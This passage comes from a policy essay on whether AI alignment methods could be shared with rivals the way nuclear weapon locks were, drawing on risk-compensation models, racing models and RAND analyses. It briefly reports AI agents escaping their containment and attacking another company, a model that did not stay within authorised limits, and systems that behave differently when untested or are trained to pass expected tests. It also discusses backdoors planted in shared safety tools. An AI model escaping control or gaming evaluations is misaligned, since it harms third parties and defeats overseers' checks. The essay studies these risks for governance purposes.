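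The same question arises for Pakistan. The Nautilus Institute says that smaller nuclear powers can choose from many controls, including rules that require several people to act together and simpler devices that delay unauthorised use. How complex the technology is therefore depends partly on which device officials offer. Ding's theory explains why the United States could not easily share a Category F lock, but not why American officials did not offer something simpler. The legal and political objections seem to explain more of that decision.

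### Could the Cox Report and the treaty explain the refusals alone?

If the Cox Report and the NPT were enough to stop the sharing of locks with China and Pakistan, Ding's theory would not be needed to explain those two cases.

The timing supports Ding's reply that the Cox Report does not explain the Chinese case, which he starts in 1990. The report came out in 1999, after the United States had turned down Agnew's request and, in 1994, limited the first laboratory projects to non-proliferation and safeguards. But most officials in Washington already worried about Chinese espionage in 1994, and that worry could have led to both the limits and, later, the report.

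The treaty explains less about China than about Pakistan. Even Steven Miller's strict reading would not have barred help to China, but it clearly bars help to Pakistan. *The New York Times* also attributed the final American decision to legal restrictions. Ding can reply that the same treaty did not stop the fences, but lawyers could reasonably have treated a device inside a warhead differently. The refusal to help Pakistan therefore does little to support one explanation over the other.

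### Is trust the right word?

Another question is whether the engineers lacked trust or only permission. Hecker writes that scientific cooperation between the United States and China followed the political opening of the early 1970s, with nuclear science soon afterwards. Brandt and Hecker say that their work with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020 built on long relationships between the two countries' scientists. Those relationships did not produce cooperation on warheads. NTI reports that official contact on nuclear security later broke down while unofficial experts kept meeting.

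Trust between scientists may be necessary for sharing a complex device, but it is not enough. In the Russian case, both governments allowed the scientists' contacts to grow, although the Americans started before Washington had replied to them. In the Chinese case, the State Department kept warheads off the agenda from the start. A complete theory would have to account for the trust of the officials who issue permits as well as that of the engineers, and officials' trust depends much more on ordinary politics.

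RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the history of locks that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The Russian case supports this, since the laboratories built on what they had learned in 1988. The Soviet case of the 1960s supports it only weakly, because McNaughton's speech did not depend on friendship with Soviet engineers.

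Sidney Graybeal, one of the American negotiators of the 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war, told Caldwell that the United States had been prepared to give Soviet negotiators information about locks but did not because they showed no interest. This fits Ding's theory if the Soviets were unwilling to discuss complex controls with an enemy. But they may equally have had controls that already satisfied them, and Mark Kramer's dates suggest that work on controls for their strategic missiles had begun several years earlier.

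The two explanations are compatible. In the inequality, complexity raises S, because engineers must reveal more to explain a complex device. A lack of trust shrinks p₀ − p₁, because a device prevents no accidents if the receiving state cannot build it or does not dare to install it. Ding's theory is most useful for explaining what determines these two quantities, which the older writers mostly took as given. It is less convincing as a replacement for E and D, since the evidence on Pakistan and on Agnew's request suggests that law and politics could block even simple help.

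### The dilemma of trusted contacts

Ding's theory implies that better locks are riskier for a state to share, because the contacts that let engineers pass on knowledge about safety can also let them pass on knowledge about weapons. A state can describe a simple lock in public with little risk, but a skilled thief may defeat that lock. Advanced locks protect better, but explaining one takes long conversations between people who know how warheads work, and no government can check everything they say.

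Sharing is riskier when one side knows much more than the other. According to Hecker, the United States was ahead of China in every area of nuclear cooperation when contacts began, and China was eager to learn. China therefore stood to gain more from a careless remark. The United States and Russia were closer in knowledge because both had been designing warheads for decades.

Research on civil nuclear power suggests some caution about the frequent assumption that any nuclear knowledge will end up in weapons. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes give a state more technical ability, but they also make it easier for others to gather intelligence about it and put pressure on it. The comparison with locks is loose,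 because a state that wants a lock already has the bomb, and the fear is that it will build better bombs.

But the giving state also learns from contact. Collins and colleagues count influence and intelligence among the reasons to help new nuclear states, and Danny Stillman's nine trips to China show how much a visitor could learn. This eases the dilemma for the giving state but worsens it for the receiving one. If China or Pakistan knew that American engineers were also there to gather intelligence, it had good reason to keep them away from its warheads, and the engineers could not help with the most advanced locks without seeing them.

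## Can safety help lead a rival to take more risks?

A rival that gets good locks for its nuclear weapons could use the extra safety to keep more of them ready to fire. Some officials in Washington feared this when their government told Moscow about American locks in the 1960s. Economists call this response risk compensation, taking more risks because a safety measure has made each one smaller.

### Peltzman's drivers

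The best-known study of risk compensation is about cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, and energy-absorbing steering columns. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that such rules make accidents less harmful to drivers, who respond by driving less carefully. He found that the rules had not reduced road deaths, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. More pedestrians and other people outside the cars died, which cancelled out the gains for people inside.

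Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, replied that several researchers had found seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants. This finding alone does not refute Peltzman, who thought the extra deaths happened outside the car. But Peltzman worked from trends in published death figures and economic variables, and such trends can have many causes.

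*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984), a later analysis of trends over time, found that drivers took some extra risks, but the protection from car safety devices appeared to "swamp" this effect. Crandall and Graham thought policy makers should ask how much extra risk people take in response to safety devices, and the same question applies to weapon locks.

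### Weapons in pieces

A government that trusts its locks can fit warheads to missiles in peacetime, spread them among more units or give local commanders more freedom to use them. It may already want to do this, because dispersed, ready weapons are harder for an enemy to destroy. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of President Dwight Eisenhower, who authorised commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion if they could not reach him. He knew this raised the risk that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war. A leader in his position might delegate more if he had good locks.

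The political scientist Peter Feaver argued that some states are safer if they keep their weapons in pieces, because a thief or a rebellious officer would have to collect all the parts and know how to assemble them. A lock alone protects less well than this separation, but a state that has locks may well start storing its weapons assembled so that its army can fire quickly.

The usual reply is that Pakistan would assemble its weapons in a crisis anyway, because India is next door and Pakistani generals would not want to be caught with the parts in different buildings. As with the Soviet warheads in Cuba, a lock would still work after separation ended. But the reply is weaker for the long periods between crises.

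American history gives the reply some support. US bombers flew on alert with live nuclear weapons years before all of them had coded controls, so fear of a Soviet attack was enough to make the United States take this risk without the locks.

### How many more alerts would cancel the benefit?

A simple calculation shows how much compensation it would take to make the help harmful. All the numbers are invented. The risk of an accidental or unauthorised explosion in a given year is

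risk = chance of going on alert × chance of an explosion while on alert

Suppose a state without locks has a 10 per cent chance of going on alert, and a 5 per cent chance of an explosion if it does. Its overall risk of an explosion is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one in 200. Locks cut the chance of an explosion during an alert to 1 per cent. If the state goes on alert as often as before, its overall risk falls to 0.001. The help raises the overall risk only if the chance of going on alert rises above 50 per cent, because 0.50 × 0.01 is also 0.005.

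Sharing locks raises the risk only if alerts grow by more than the factor by which the locks cut accidents, which here is five. A poor lock that cut the chance of an explosion only from 5 to 4 per cent would do harm if the chance of an alert rose above 12.5 per cent. If a state already had more than a 20 per cent chance of going on alert, even staying on alert permanently would not cancel the benefit of the better lock.

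The calculation leaves out the danger that a government on alert will mistake a false alarm for an attack and order a launch. Locks do not reduce this danger, because the government has the codes. Suppose it adds 2 percentage points to the danger of each alert. With a 10 per cent chance of an alert, the risk without locks is then 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.007. With locks, each alert carries a 3 per cent danger, so sharing them raises the total risk if the chance of an alert rises above about 23 per cent, less than half the earlier threshold. Sharing locks therefore makes more sense with a state whose main problem is disobedient officers than with one whose leaders might panic.

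### Cutting corners to win

Researchers have modeled a similar problem in races to build a powerful technology, where competitors can go faster by taking less care. The earliest of these models, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

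Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. But a team that wins one time in *n* also bears 1/*n* of the added danger. The teams stop cutting corners when the two effects balance:

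*s* × *e* / µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues do not model shared safety knowledge. They mention sharing technologies or discoveries only as a way to build trust and so reduce enmity, which always lowers the risk in their model. But a small change to their equation, which they did not make, shows how risk compensation could work. Suppose every team receives a safety method that makes corner-cutting less dangerous, so that a team that cuts half the corners faces less than a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the results are:

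| Danger of corner-cutting, compared with before | Share of corners each team cuts | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no new method) | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 75% | 60% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 25% | 100% | 25% |

A modest improvement in safety methods makes a disaster more likely, because the teams respond by cutting many more corners. Once they have no corners left to cut, further improvements reduce the risk.

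### When two states can wait

Stafford and colleagues consider two states that can also wait until they understand a technology better. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and may move up in each period. It can deploy any version of the technology up to its own level, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that deploys a weaker version than it could build runs less risk, and at level 3 the technology is perfectly safe. A disaster is worse for a state than losing. When the model has more than one equilibrium, they report the least dangerous one.

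In one example, one state leads, enmity is fairly low, and a state risks causing a disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it can build. If the chance of disaster is above about 20 per cent, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Safety research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would raise the total risk, because both states would switch to deploying their most powerful version. Any further improvement would lower the risk, since neither state could respond by taking more risk.

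In the model, states are willing to deploy more dangerous versions when enmity is higher, so a safety improvement is more likely to help. A state would therefore have less to fear from sharing safety methods with a bitter enemy than with a cautious rival. But more enmity never lowers the total risk in the model, and often raises it.

The effect also depends on whether the help lets the laggard catch up. If the laggard hates losing and its technology has a decent chance of working, it will gamble while it is behind. Once it catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can then get the same performance more safely. If it minds losing only moderately, or its technology is poor, it waits while it is behind, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

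Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it is good enough to reduce the danger substantially. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have avoided because they fear terrible mistakes. A small safety improvement might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to use, even though they were still very dangerous. Researchers could instead work on making a less powerful version safer, so that states have a reason to choose it.

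This advice has a drawback where states are already deploying the most powerful version, because every month of delay leaves them with the more dangerous one. To follow it, a researcher would have to know how cautious the rival is, and the rival has good reason to exaggerate its caution.

### Safety and performance

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains another model that Trager worked on with Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. Companies choose between safety and performance, and each level of safety limits the performance they can reach. A breakthrough in alignment, which everyone learns about, lets them build equally capable systems more safely. They can keep the extra safety or give it up to build more capable, riskier systems and beat their competitors. In some cases, competition leads them to give up all of it.

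Companies cannot use safety help to push performance further if they are already at the boundary where more performance is too expensive to be practical. Any safety improvement then reduces the risk. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at this boundary, so they are the ones a shared method is most certain to make safer. More careful companies have room to speed up, so only a large improvement is sure to make them safer.

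Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety improvement is highly unlikely to raise the total risk in practice. In the model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the rule for choosing the winner takes a particular form. The table above also assumes a method that helps at every level and a race that the highest score always wins. In a less extreme race, competition would more likely reduce the benefit than reverse it, much as Crandall and Graham found with cars. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research makes AI systems more capable and so moves the boundary.

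### What a rival learns about the race

A state that shares a safety method may also reveal how advanced it is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with the same two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if both teams' capabilities become public. This is because a leading team that knows its rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk. States that learn they are close may race harder, while a state that learns it is far behind may give up. A state that overestimates its rival may also spend too much on performance and too little on safety, which better information would correct.

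The giving state can also ask for restraint in return, as in the pact modelled in *The IAEA Solution*. This addresses risk compensation directly, because a laggard would lose the help if it used it to take more risks. But when the rewards for winning are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. The leader must also be able to check whether the laggard is keeping its promise, which the United States often could not do with the equipment it gave Pakistan.

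### Evidence from real people

All these results come from mathematics and chosen numbers. The researchers did not estimate the risk of disaster, the level of enmity or the position of the performance boundary from the behaviour of real AI companies or governments.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to the opponent's last move. Their attitude to risk alone did not explain their choices. This supports the idea that laggards are dangerous, but the participants were not running AI companies, and the experiment did not test what happens when a leader shares a safety method.

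To test this on real developers, researchers would need to follow a company that received a safety method from a competitor. They would have to find out whether it then released more capable models or let its agents work with less supervision, and whether it had fewer serious incidents for the same amount of use. They would also have to separate the effect of the method from everything else that changed, which was the problem with Peltzman's data. Researchers studying cars had many years of accident records, but few companies build the most capable AI models, and outsiders often do not learn which safety methods those companies use.

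## In what ways is alignment research unlike a weapon lock?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI policy from nuclear history, on subjects from the early development of powerful technologies to domestic safety rules. The comparison with weapon locks rests on a narrower idea, that a state can protect itself by helping a rival keep a dangerous technology under control. Some writers apply the comparison to autonomous weapons and others to AI in general, but it fits autonomous weapons more closely.

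### What Matheny and the commission proposed

Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI" in 2020, according to Jeffrey Ding. Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. In autumn 2020 he was a guest on NSCAI's podcast, *National Security Commission on AI*, for an episode about cooperation.

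His phrase covers AI in general, but nobody had designed the device he was calling for, and the phrase does not specify what the device would prevent. It could keep unauthorised people from using a powerful AI system, or keep the system from doing things its users had not authorised. Matheny did not always mean cooperation with rivals, either. The working group he discussed in CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China* was for American allies.

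The commission's 2021 report was more specific. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended research into features that would stop unauthorised people from using a sophisticated autonomous weapon or reprogramming its key settings. This is very close to a weapon lock, since a thief could not use the weapon. The commission also wanted to talk to Russia and China about how unsafe systems could start a conflict by accident. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and "tripwires" that would keep a conflict from escalating without a human decision.

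Others have since applied the comparison to AI as a whole. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that adversaries could share AI safety technology much as Americans and Soviets shared expertise on restricting access to nuclear weapons. RAND likewise suggested that the United States might again have an interest of its own in keeping a competitor safer.

A coded lock controls who can use a weapon, whereas alignment concerns what an AI system does after an authorised person has started it. A lock would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's staff were entitled to run the agents that carried it out. Alignment is therefore closer to nuclear safety, which keeps a weapon from going off without an order, for example in a truck fire. But an AI system, unlike a bomb, can look for ways around its safeguards, and OpenAI's agents found a way out of the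 environment that was supposed to contain them.

### Does anyone have a working method?

When Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962, Sandia already had a working coded switch. An engineer could show that only the right code closed it, and John McNaughton could describe an existing device to Soviet officials.

No AI developer has shown that it has a comparable method for alignment. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model, so if it had known how to fix the problem quickly, it would presumably have done so and kept its launch date.

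This evidence concerns one model from one company, and it reached the public through the press. Another developer might have a better method. But OpenAI is among the companies that know most about building such systems, and it had just spent the summer dealing with the Hugging Face attack, so it is unlikely to have overlooked an easy solution. The decision also shows that OpenAI's tests could detect at least some of the bad behaviour that its training had failed to remove. A company in that position could already share its tests with a rival, even though it had no fix to share.

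Supporters of the comparison can reply that the Americans also shared unfinished work. The locks McNaughton described could not fully deal with forcible seizure but were still useful. An alignment method that prevented half of the serious failures would be useful too.

It is harder to know how much protection an alignment method gives than how much a lock gives. Engineers could work out which attacks a mechanical lock would resist and roughly how long a skilled team would need to open it. An AI developer can test a system in only some of the situations it will meet, and the system may behave differently when nobody is testing it. A method that works on this year's model may also fail on a more capable one, whereas mechanical locks from the 1960s still gave some protection in 1981 because the people trying to open them had not become much cleverer.

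Alignment research has no finished method to hand over, so sharing it today would be more like joint work between laboratories, in which both sides report what they have tried and what went wrong, than like McNaughton's speech. The Russian monitoring project was similar, except that Sandia and the Russian institutes each had a working system to compare. A recipient that mistook a partial method for a finished one might give its AI agents more freedom than the method justified. But the lack of a finished method makes sharing easier in one respect, because a company gives up less by describing an early idea than by handing over something its customers already pay for.

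### Companies hold most of the knowledge

The American government owned its nuclear weapons, paid for the laboratories that designed them and controlled the information by law. When officials decided to tell the Soviet Union about the locks, they already had the information to share.

An American president who wanted to give China an alignment method would probably have to get it from a company. In an interview republished by 80,000 Hours, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, described AI as a security technology that the government had very little to do with. In an early post about cooperation on safety, OpenAI said that ordinary regulation may work less well for AI, partly because developers know much more about the technology than regulators do.

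An AI company's interests differ from the president's because it also has to protect its sales, and it may worry more about a competitor in the same city than about one in China. But it can share a method without waiting for diplomats, unless the law forbids it. Its engineers also take their tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs, whereas weapon designers at Los Alamos could not move to a Soviet laboratory.

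Governments could still take a larger part than they do now. NSCAI wanted most American AI work to stay with companies and universities, but it thought the country could not compete with China if the government left everything to them. A government can pay for safety research and then decide who receives the results. It can also forbid exports. A transfer to China might then need both a company's consent and Washington's permission. China's request for weapon locks needed only the American government's approval, and it still failed.

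It is also less clear whom American officials should talk to about alignment research. In the 1990s the Russian weapon institutes were the obvious partners. RAND noted in January 2025 that China had no official national equivalent of the US AI Safety Institute, though several Chinese institutions did similar work and some of their senior staff supported international cooperation. RAND did not think this should stop the Americans. But an institute that studies AI safety may have little influence over the companies that train the models.

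### Much of the research is already public

American law makes warhead design information secret from the start, whereas researchers publish much of their work on alignment, and a company has to choose to keep a result secret.

One important alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and developers train the system to produce answers that get better ratings. Chinese engineers can read about it as easily as American ones. Methods like this are already public, so the U.S. government can no longer decide whether to share them.

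The decision whether to share is still open for what companies keep to themselves, such as training details, the results of failed experiments and the skill needed to make a published method work on a very large model. Ding's argument about complex technology applies again, because a rival that has read the paper may still need help from people who have made the method work.

Publishing alignment research has advantages that secret nuclear talks lacked. A Chinese engineer can check a published method without taking an American's word for it. The author does not need to visit a foreign laboratory, so a suspicious congressional committee has less to investigate. But publishing also gives the method to everyone else, including criminals, and the author cannot ask for anything in return. A leading company therefore could not offer a published method in exchange for a laggard's agreement to hold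 back.

The strongest argument for sharing the unpublished part is that Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of it themselves, so secrecy only delays them. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but answers that even a lead of a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading companies becomes much faster. That is reasonable for methods that also make a system more capable, but withholding a method that only makes a system safer mainly leaves the rival's system dangerous for longer.

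Military AI is more secret, which makes it closer to the nuclear case. The American military had published a directive on how it would develop and approve autonomous weapons, but NSCAI found that Russia and China had published nothing equivalent.

### Whose goals would an aligned system pursue?

A developer can align a system to bad intentions as easily as to good ones. RAND gives the example of human feedback, which developers can use to train a system to respect freedom and equality or to follow the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. An American company that helped a Chinese one align its models might therefore help the Party control Chinese citizens more effectively.

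A lock also serves whoever has the code. Soviet locks protected the leaders in Moscow against their own officers, and Kennedy's officials seem to have accepted this. Chinese locks would have strengthened the leadership in June 1989 if the army had split over Tiananmen Square. The objection therefore applies to locks too, but it is much more serious for AI.

Governments hope not to use their nuclear weapons, and a lock affects only whether a weapon can go off. A government could use AI every day to read private messages, censor news or direct police. It now needs people for such work, and people sometimes refuse, as one senior general did when the Chinese leadership sent the army against protesters in Beijing. His refusal did not save the protesters, because other commanders obeyed. But a ruler who depends on thousands of officers has to consider how many might refuse, and obedient AI agents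 would make that less of a concern. On this view, giving a dictatorship reliable alignment methods could remove one of the few limits on its power.

The objection can be added to the cost-benefit inequality for locks:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > S + E + D + R

The left side is still the benefit to the giver of fewer accidents, and S, E and D are still the costs in secrets, encouragement to others and politics at home. The new term, R, is the harm from making the rival's rulers more powerful. R is small for a lock, because a lock does not make a bomb more destructive. For alignment, R could be larger than all the other costs combined. RAND adds that armed forces are more likely to rely on AI they can trust, which would make China a more formidable competitor.

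One good reply is that an unreliable AI system is a poor substitute for a general with a conscience. Its failures do not come from sympathy for protesters, and may hurt them as easily as the police. Leaving a dictatorship with badly aligned systems would expose other countries to accidents without making the regime gentler.

The other reply is that published methods already give a government most of the obedience it needs for censorship. Developers cannot yet reliably control capable agents that work for a long time without supervision. Failures to control them are the most likely to harm foreigners, so these are the failures other countries would gain most from preventing. But a ruler would also like to have such agents, which weakens this reply. Some methods probably help more with preventing accidents than with controlling citizens, so the answer may differ from one method to another.

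The weight of this objection depends mainly on whether the giver is more afraid that its rival will lose control of AI or that its rival will use AI successfully. With nuclear weapons, both sides expected retaliation to deter a deliberate attack, so accidents and disobedience were a large part of the remaining danger. Nothing similar deters a government from using AI against its own people. A Chinese official considering whether to help an American company could have the same worry, since the American military would also benefit from systems it could trust.

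### Could the giver check?

American officials rarely knew what happened to the safety help they gave. Pakistan would not show them where it was using their equipment, and historians still cannot say how good the Soviet locks were. Not knowing mattered less than it might have, because a Soviet lock made Americans safer even if they never saw it, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to fit one.

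AI developers have less reason to use a safety method if it slows them down. OpenAI argued that developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that their competitors are doing the same. If so, checking whether rivals use a safety method matters more for alignment than it did for locks, because a company that cannot tell what its rival is doing may stop using the method.

NSCAI saw no feasible way for states to show each other whether a weapon was autonomous or what it could do. Inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and no state would allow this because it would endanger the weapon's security. The commission was discussing a ban on autonomous weapons, but the same problem would arise if a state wanted to know whether its rival had used a particular alignment method. Even full access might not be enough, because an AI model's behaviour comes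 largely from billions of numbers set during training, which an inspector cannot read like ordinary code.

Commercial AI is easier for outsiders to test than a nuclear warhead. Americans could not buy a Soviet warhead, but anyone can use a chatbot that a company sells, and some developers let people download the model itself. An American laboratory could give a Chinese model the same difficult tasks before and after its developer received a safety method, and see whether it misbehaved less often. The laboratory would not learn which method the developer had used, but the result is what matters to the rest of the world. These tests would not cover models that companies use only internally or that armies use in secret, and some of the worst failures could start there. A company could also train a model to do well on the tests it expects.

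NSCAI wanted the Defense and Energy Departments to develop ways of showing that a military system works as intended without revealing sensitive details. The filter on the measuring cable in 1988 did much the same for nuclear tests. But both sides in that experiment knew which number they needed, whereas researchers do not yet agree on a number that would show whether an AI system is aligned.

States sometimes gain from promises that they cannot check. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) recommended that the United States declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons and press Russia and China to do the same. Nobody could verify such statements, but NSCAI thought they could make each country less afraid that the others were automating their launch decisions, and so less tempted to automate its own first. This works only if the promise is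 believable, and NSCAI expected that Russian and Chinese commitments to ban autonomous weapons would be empty.

### Where the comparison holds

The main reason for sharing locks applies to AI at least as strongly. A Soviet nuclear accident endangered Americans mainly if leaders mistook it for an attack, but an AI agent that escapes its developer's control can reach computers in another country directly, as OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's. RAND also lists the risks of international crises caused by military system failures and large accidents in parts of the economy that depend on AI.

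Receivers also have the same reason to be suspicious. Pakistani officers feared that an American lock would contain a hidden kill switch. A Chinese company might fear that an American monitoring program would send information back to the United States, or that an American model was built to approve certain dangerous actions. Inspecting a model for such a flaw may be even harder than inspecting a microchip. The solution that worked for the Soviet Union is still available. The giver can describe a method and let the receiver build its own version. Sharing a published method this way is easy, but building a good version may take skills that the receiver does not have.

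Early contact may matter as much for AI as it did for nuclear weapons, though it did not get American and Chinese weapon scientists permission to discuss warheads. RAND suggests inexpensive, regular meetings where experts get to know each other and restate what they agree on, without discussing how to build more capable systems.

Sullivan's view of relations with China also supports this. In the interview that 80,000 Hours republished, he described competition as a "chronic condition" that no grand bargain would cure, and argued for guardrails that would let the two countries compete without fighting. American and Soviet weapon scientists met during the Cold War, and if Sullivan is right, engineers who wait for friendlier relations before they meet will wait a long time.

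## Which AI safety methods could be shared without strengthening a rival?

A method that makes an AI system safer can also make it more useful, whereas a lock on a nuclear weapon does not make the weapon more powerful. An American company or official who wants to help Chinese developers with safety therefore has to consider how else each method would help them.

### Four risks and four areas of research

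Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, worked out a way to compare the options. They name four risks that a government takes when its researchers work with a rival's on AI safety:

1. The work may advance what the best AI systems anywhere can do, including dangerous things.
2. It may help the rival more than the giver and so narrow the giver's lead.
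3. It may expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do, for example, researchers may need to know the weak points of their own country's networks.
4. It may give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as planting a hidden flaw, or backdoor, in software that both sides will use.

They then rated four research areas where countries had begun to cooperate or where cooperation had prominent supporters. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, including companies' frameworks for what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Infrastructure is shared computers and software for research. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

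| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

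Verification methods are good candidates for sharing because they mostly confirm what a developer has already claimed and do not improve the system. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft observe their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Rivals could agree in advance which facts about a model or data centre they will check. If they develop the tools together, each has more reason to trust the results. One side might hide a backdoor in a tool to cheat later, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

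Protocols are the safest to share because they record what all the participants already know. The risk is mainly political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries.

If protocols are safe to share because they contain nothing new, a rival will not learn much from them. Bucknall and colleagues looked only at the risks of sharing and left the benefits of each area to later work, so their ratings favour help that transfers little, much as it was easier to give Pakistan a fence than a nuclear weapon lock. They call the ratings preliminary, and they did not rate methods for training a model to behave well, which make up much of alignment research. They mention training from human feedback mainly as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance.

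### RAND's shorter list

RAND was more cautious a few months earlier, in January 2025. It concluded that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters with China and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead.

RAND's main worry was that safety research can make AI systems more capable. Developers can use a test of a model's hacking ability to train it to hack. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, can also suggest better designs, and RAND notes that it has inspired more efficient systems in a few cases. These systems are no safer, but they help developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese companies are because American export controls limit their supply.

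RAND also feared that better "seatbelts and brakes" would let Chinese organisations drive faster, which is another case of risk compensation. It admits that non-technical talks could have the same effect, so its preference for them depends on how great the danger of leaking technical knowledge is.

The United States could also learn from such talks. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. RAND thought China's experience might help them design a reporting scheme.

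RAND and Bucknall and colleagues agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both would start by sharing risk management procedures, and two of the Bucknall paper's 22 authors worked at RAND. They differ over verification, which RAND's commentary does not discuss but its general advice would exclude. They also differ over evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider harder to share but do not advise against sharing.

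*Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, lists subjects for unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese. It includes some technical methods that do little to raise capability, such as ways to keep several AI systems safe when they interact, to stop a system from seeking excessive influence, and to detect abnormal behavior. Allowing only such methods is more useful than banning technical subjects if researchers can tell which methods raise capability.

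### How much does safety research raise capability?

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) advises safety researchers to run ordinary performance tests on a model before and after they apply their method. If the model becomes safer and its general performance stays the same, the method has few side effects that a rival could exploit.

Many supposed measures of safety would not show whether a method could be shared without strengthening a rival. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety tests rise with general capability, so a company can train a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. The paper also found that it is hard to predict which tests have this problem.

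More recent evidence is more mixed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that gains in capability and safety are only partly correlated. Training aimed specifically at safety made agents less vulnerable than one would expect from a general increase in capability. This suggests that a developer can share much of the safety improvement without sharing the capability gains.

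Safety training can even make a model worse at other things, which researchers call the safety tax. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports experiments with models that reason through a problem before they answer. Training them to reason made them less safe, and safety training afterwards restored the safety but cost some of the reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change as

Δ = reasoning performance after safety training − reasoning performance before

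A negative Δ is a tax. A positive Δ is what worries RAND, because it means the safety method has made the model more capable. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 mathematics problems before safety training. If it solves 55 afterwards, the tax is five points. If it solves 63, anyone who shares the method also gives away a three-point gain.

Some newer methods seem to have almost no effect on general capability. *SAVeR²* presents one designed to avoid any loss of it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes another, which adds artificial text to a model's initial training data, and reports a marginal effect on general capability. It also notes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that has few drawbacks for them.

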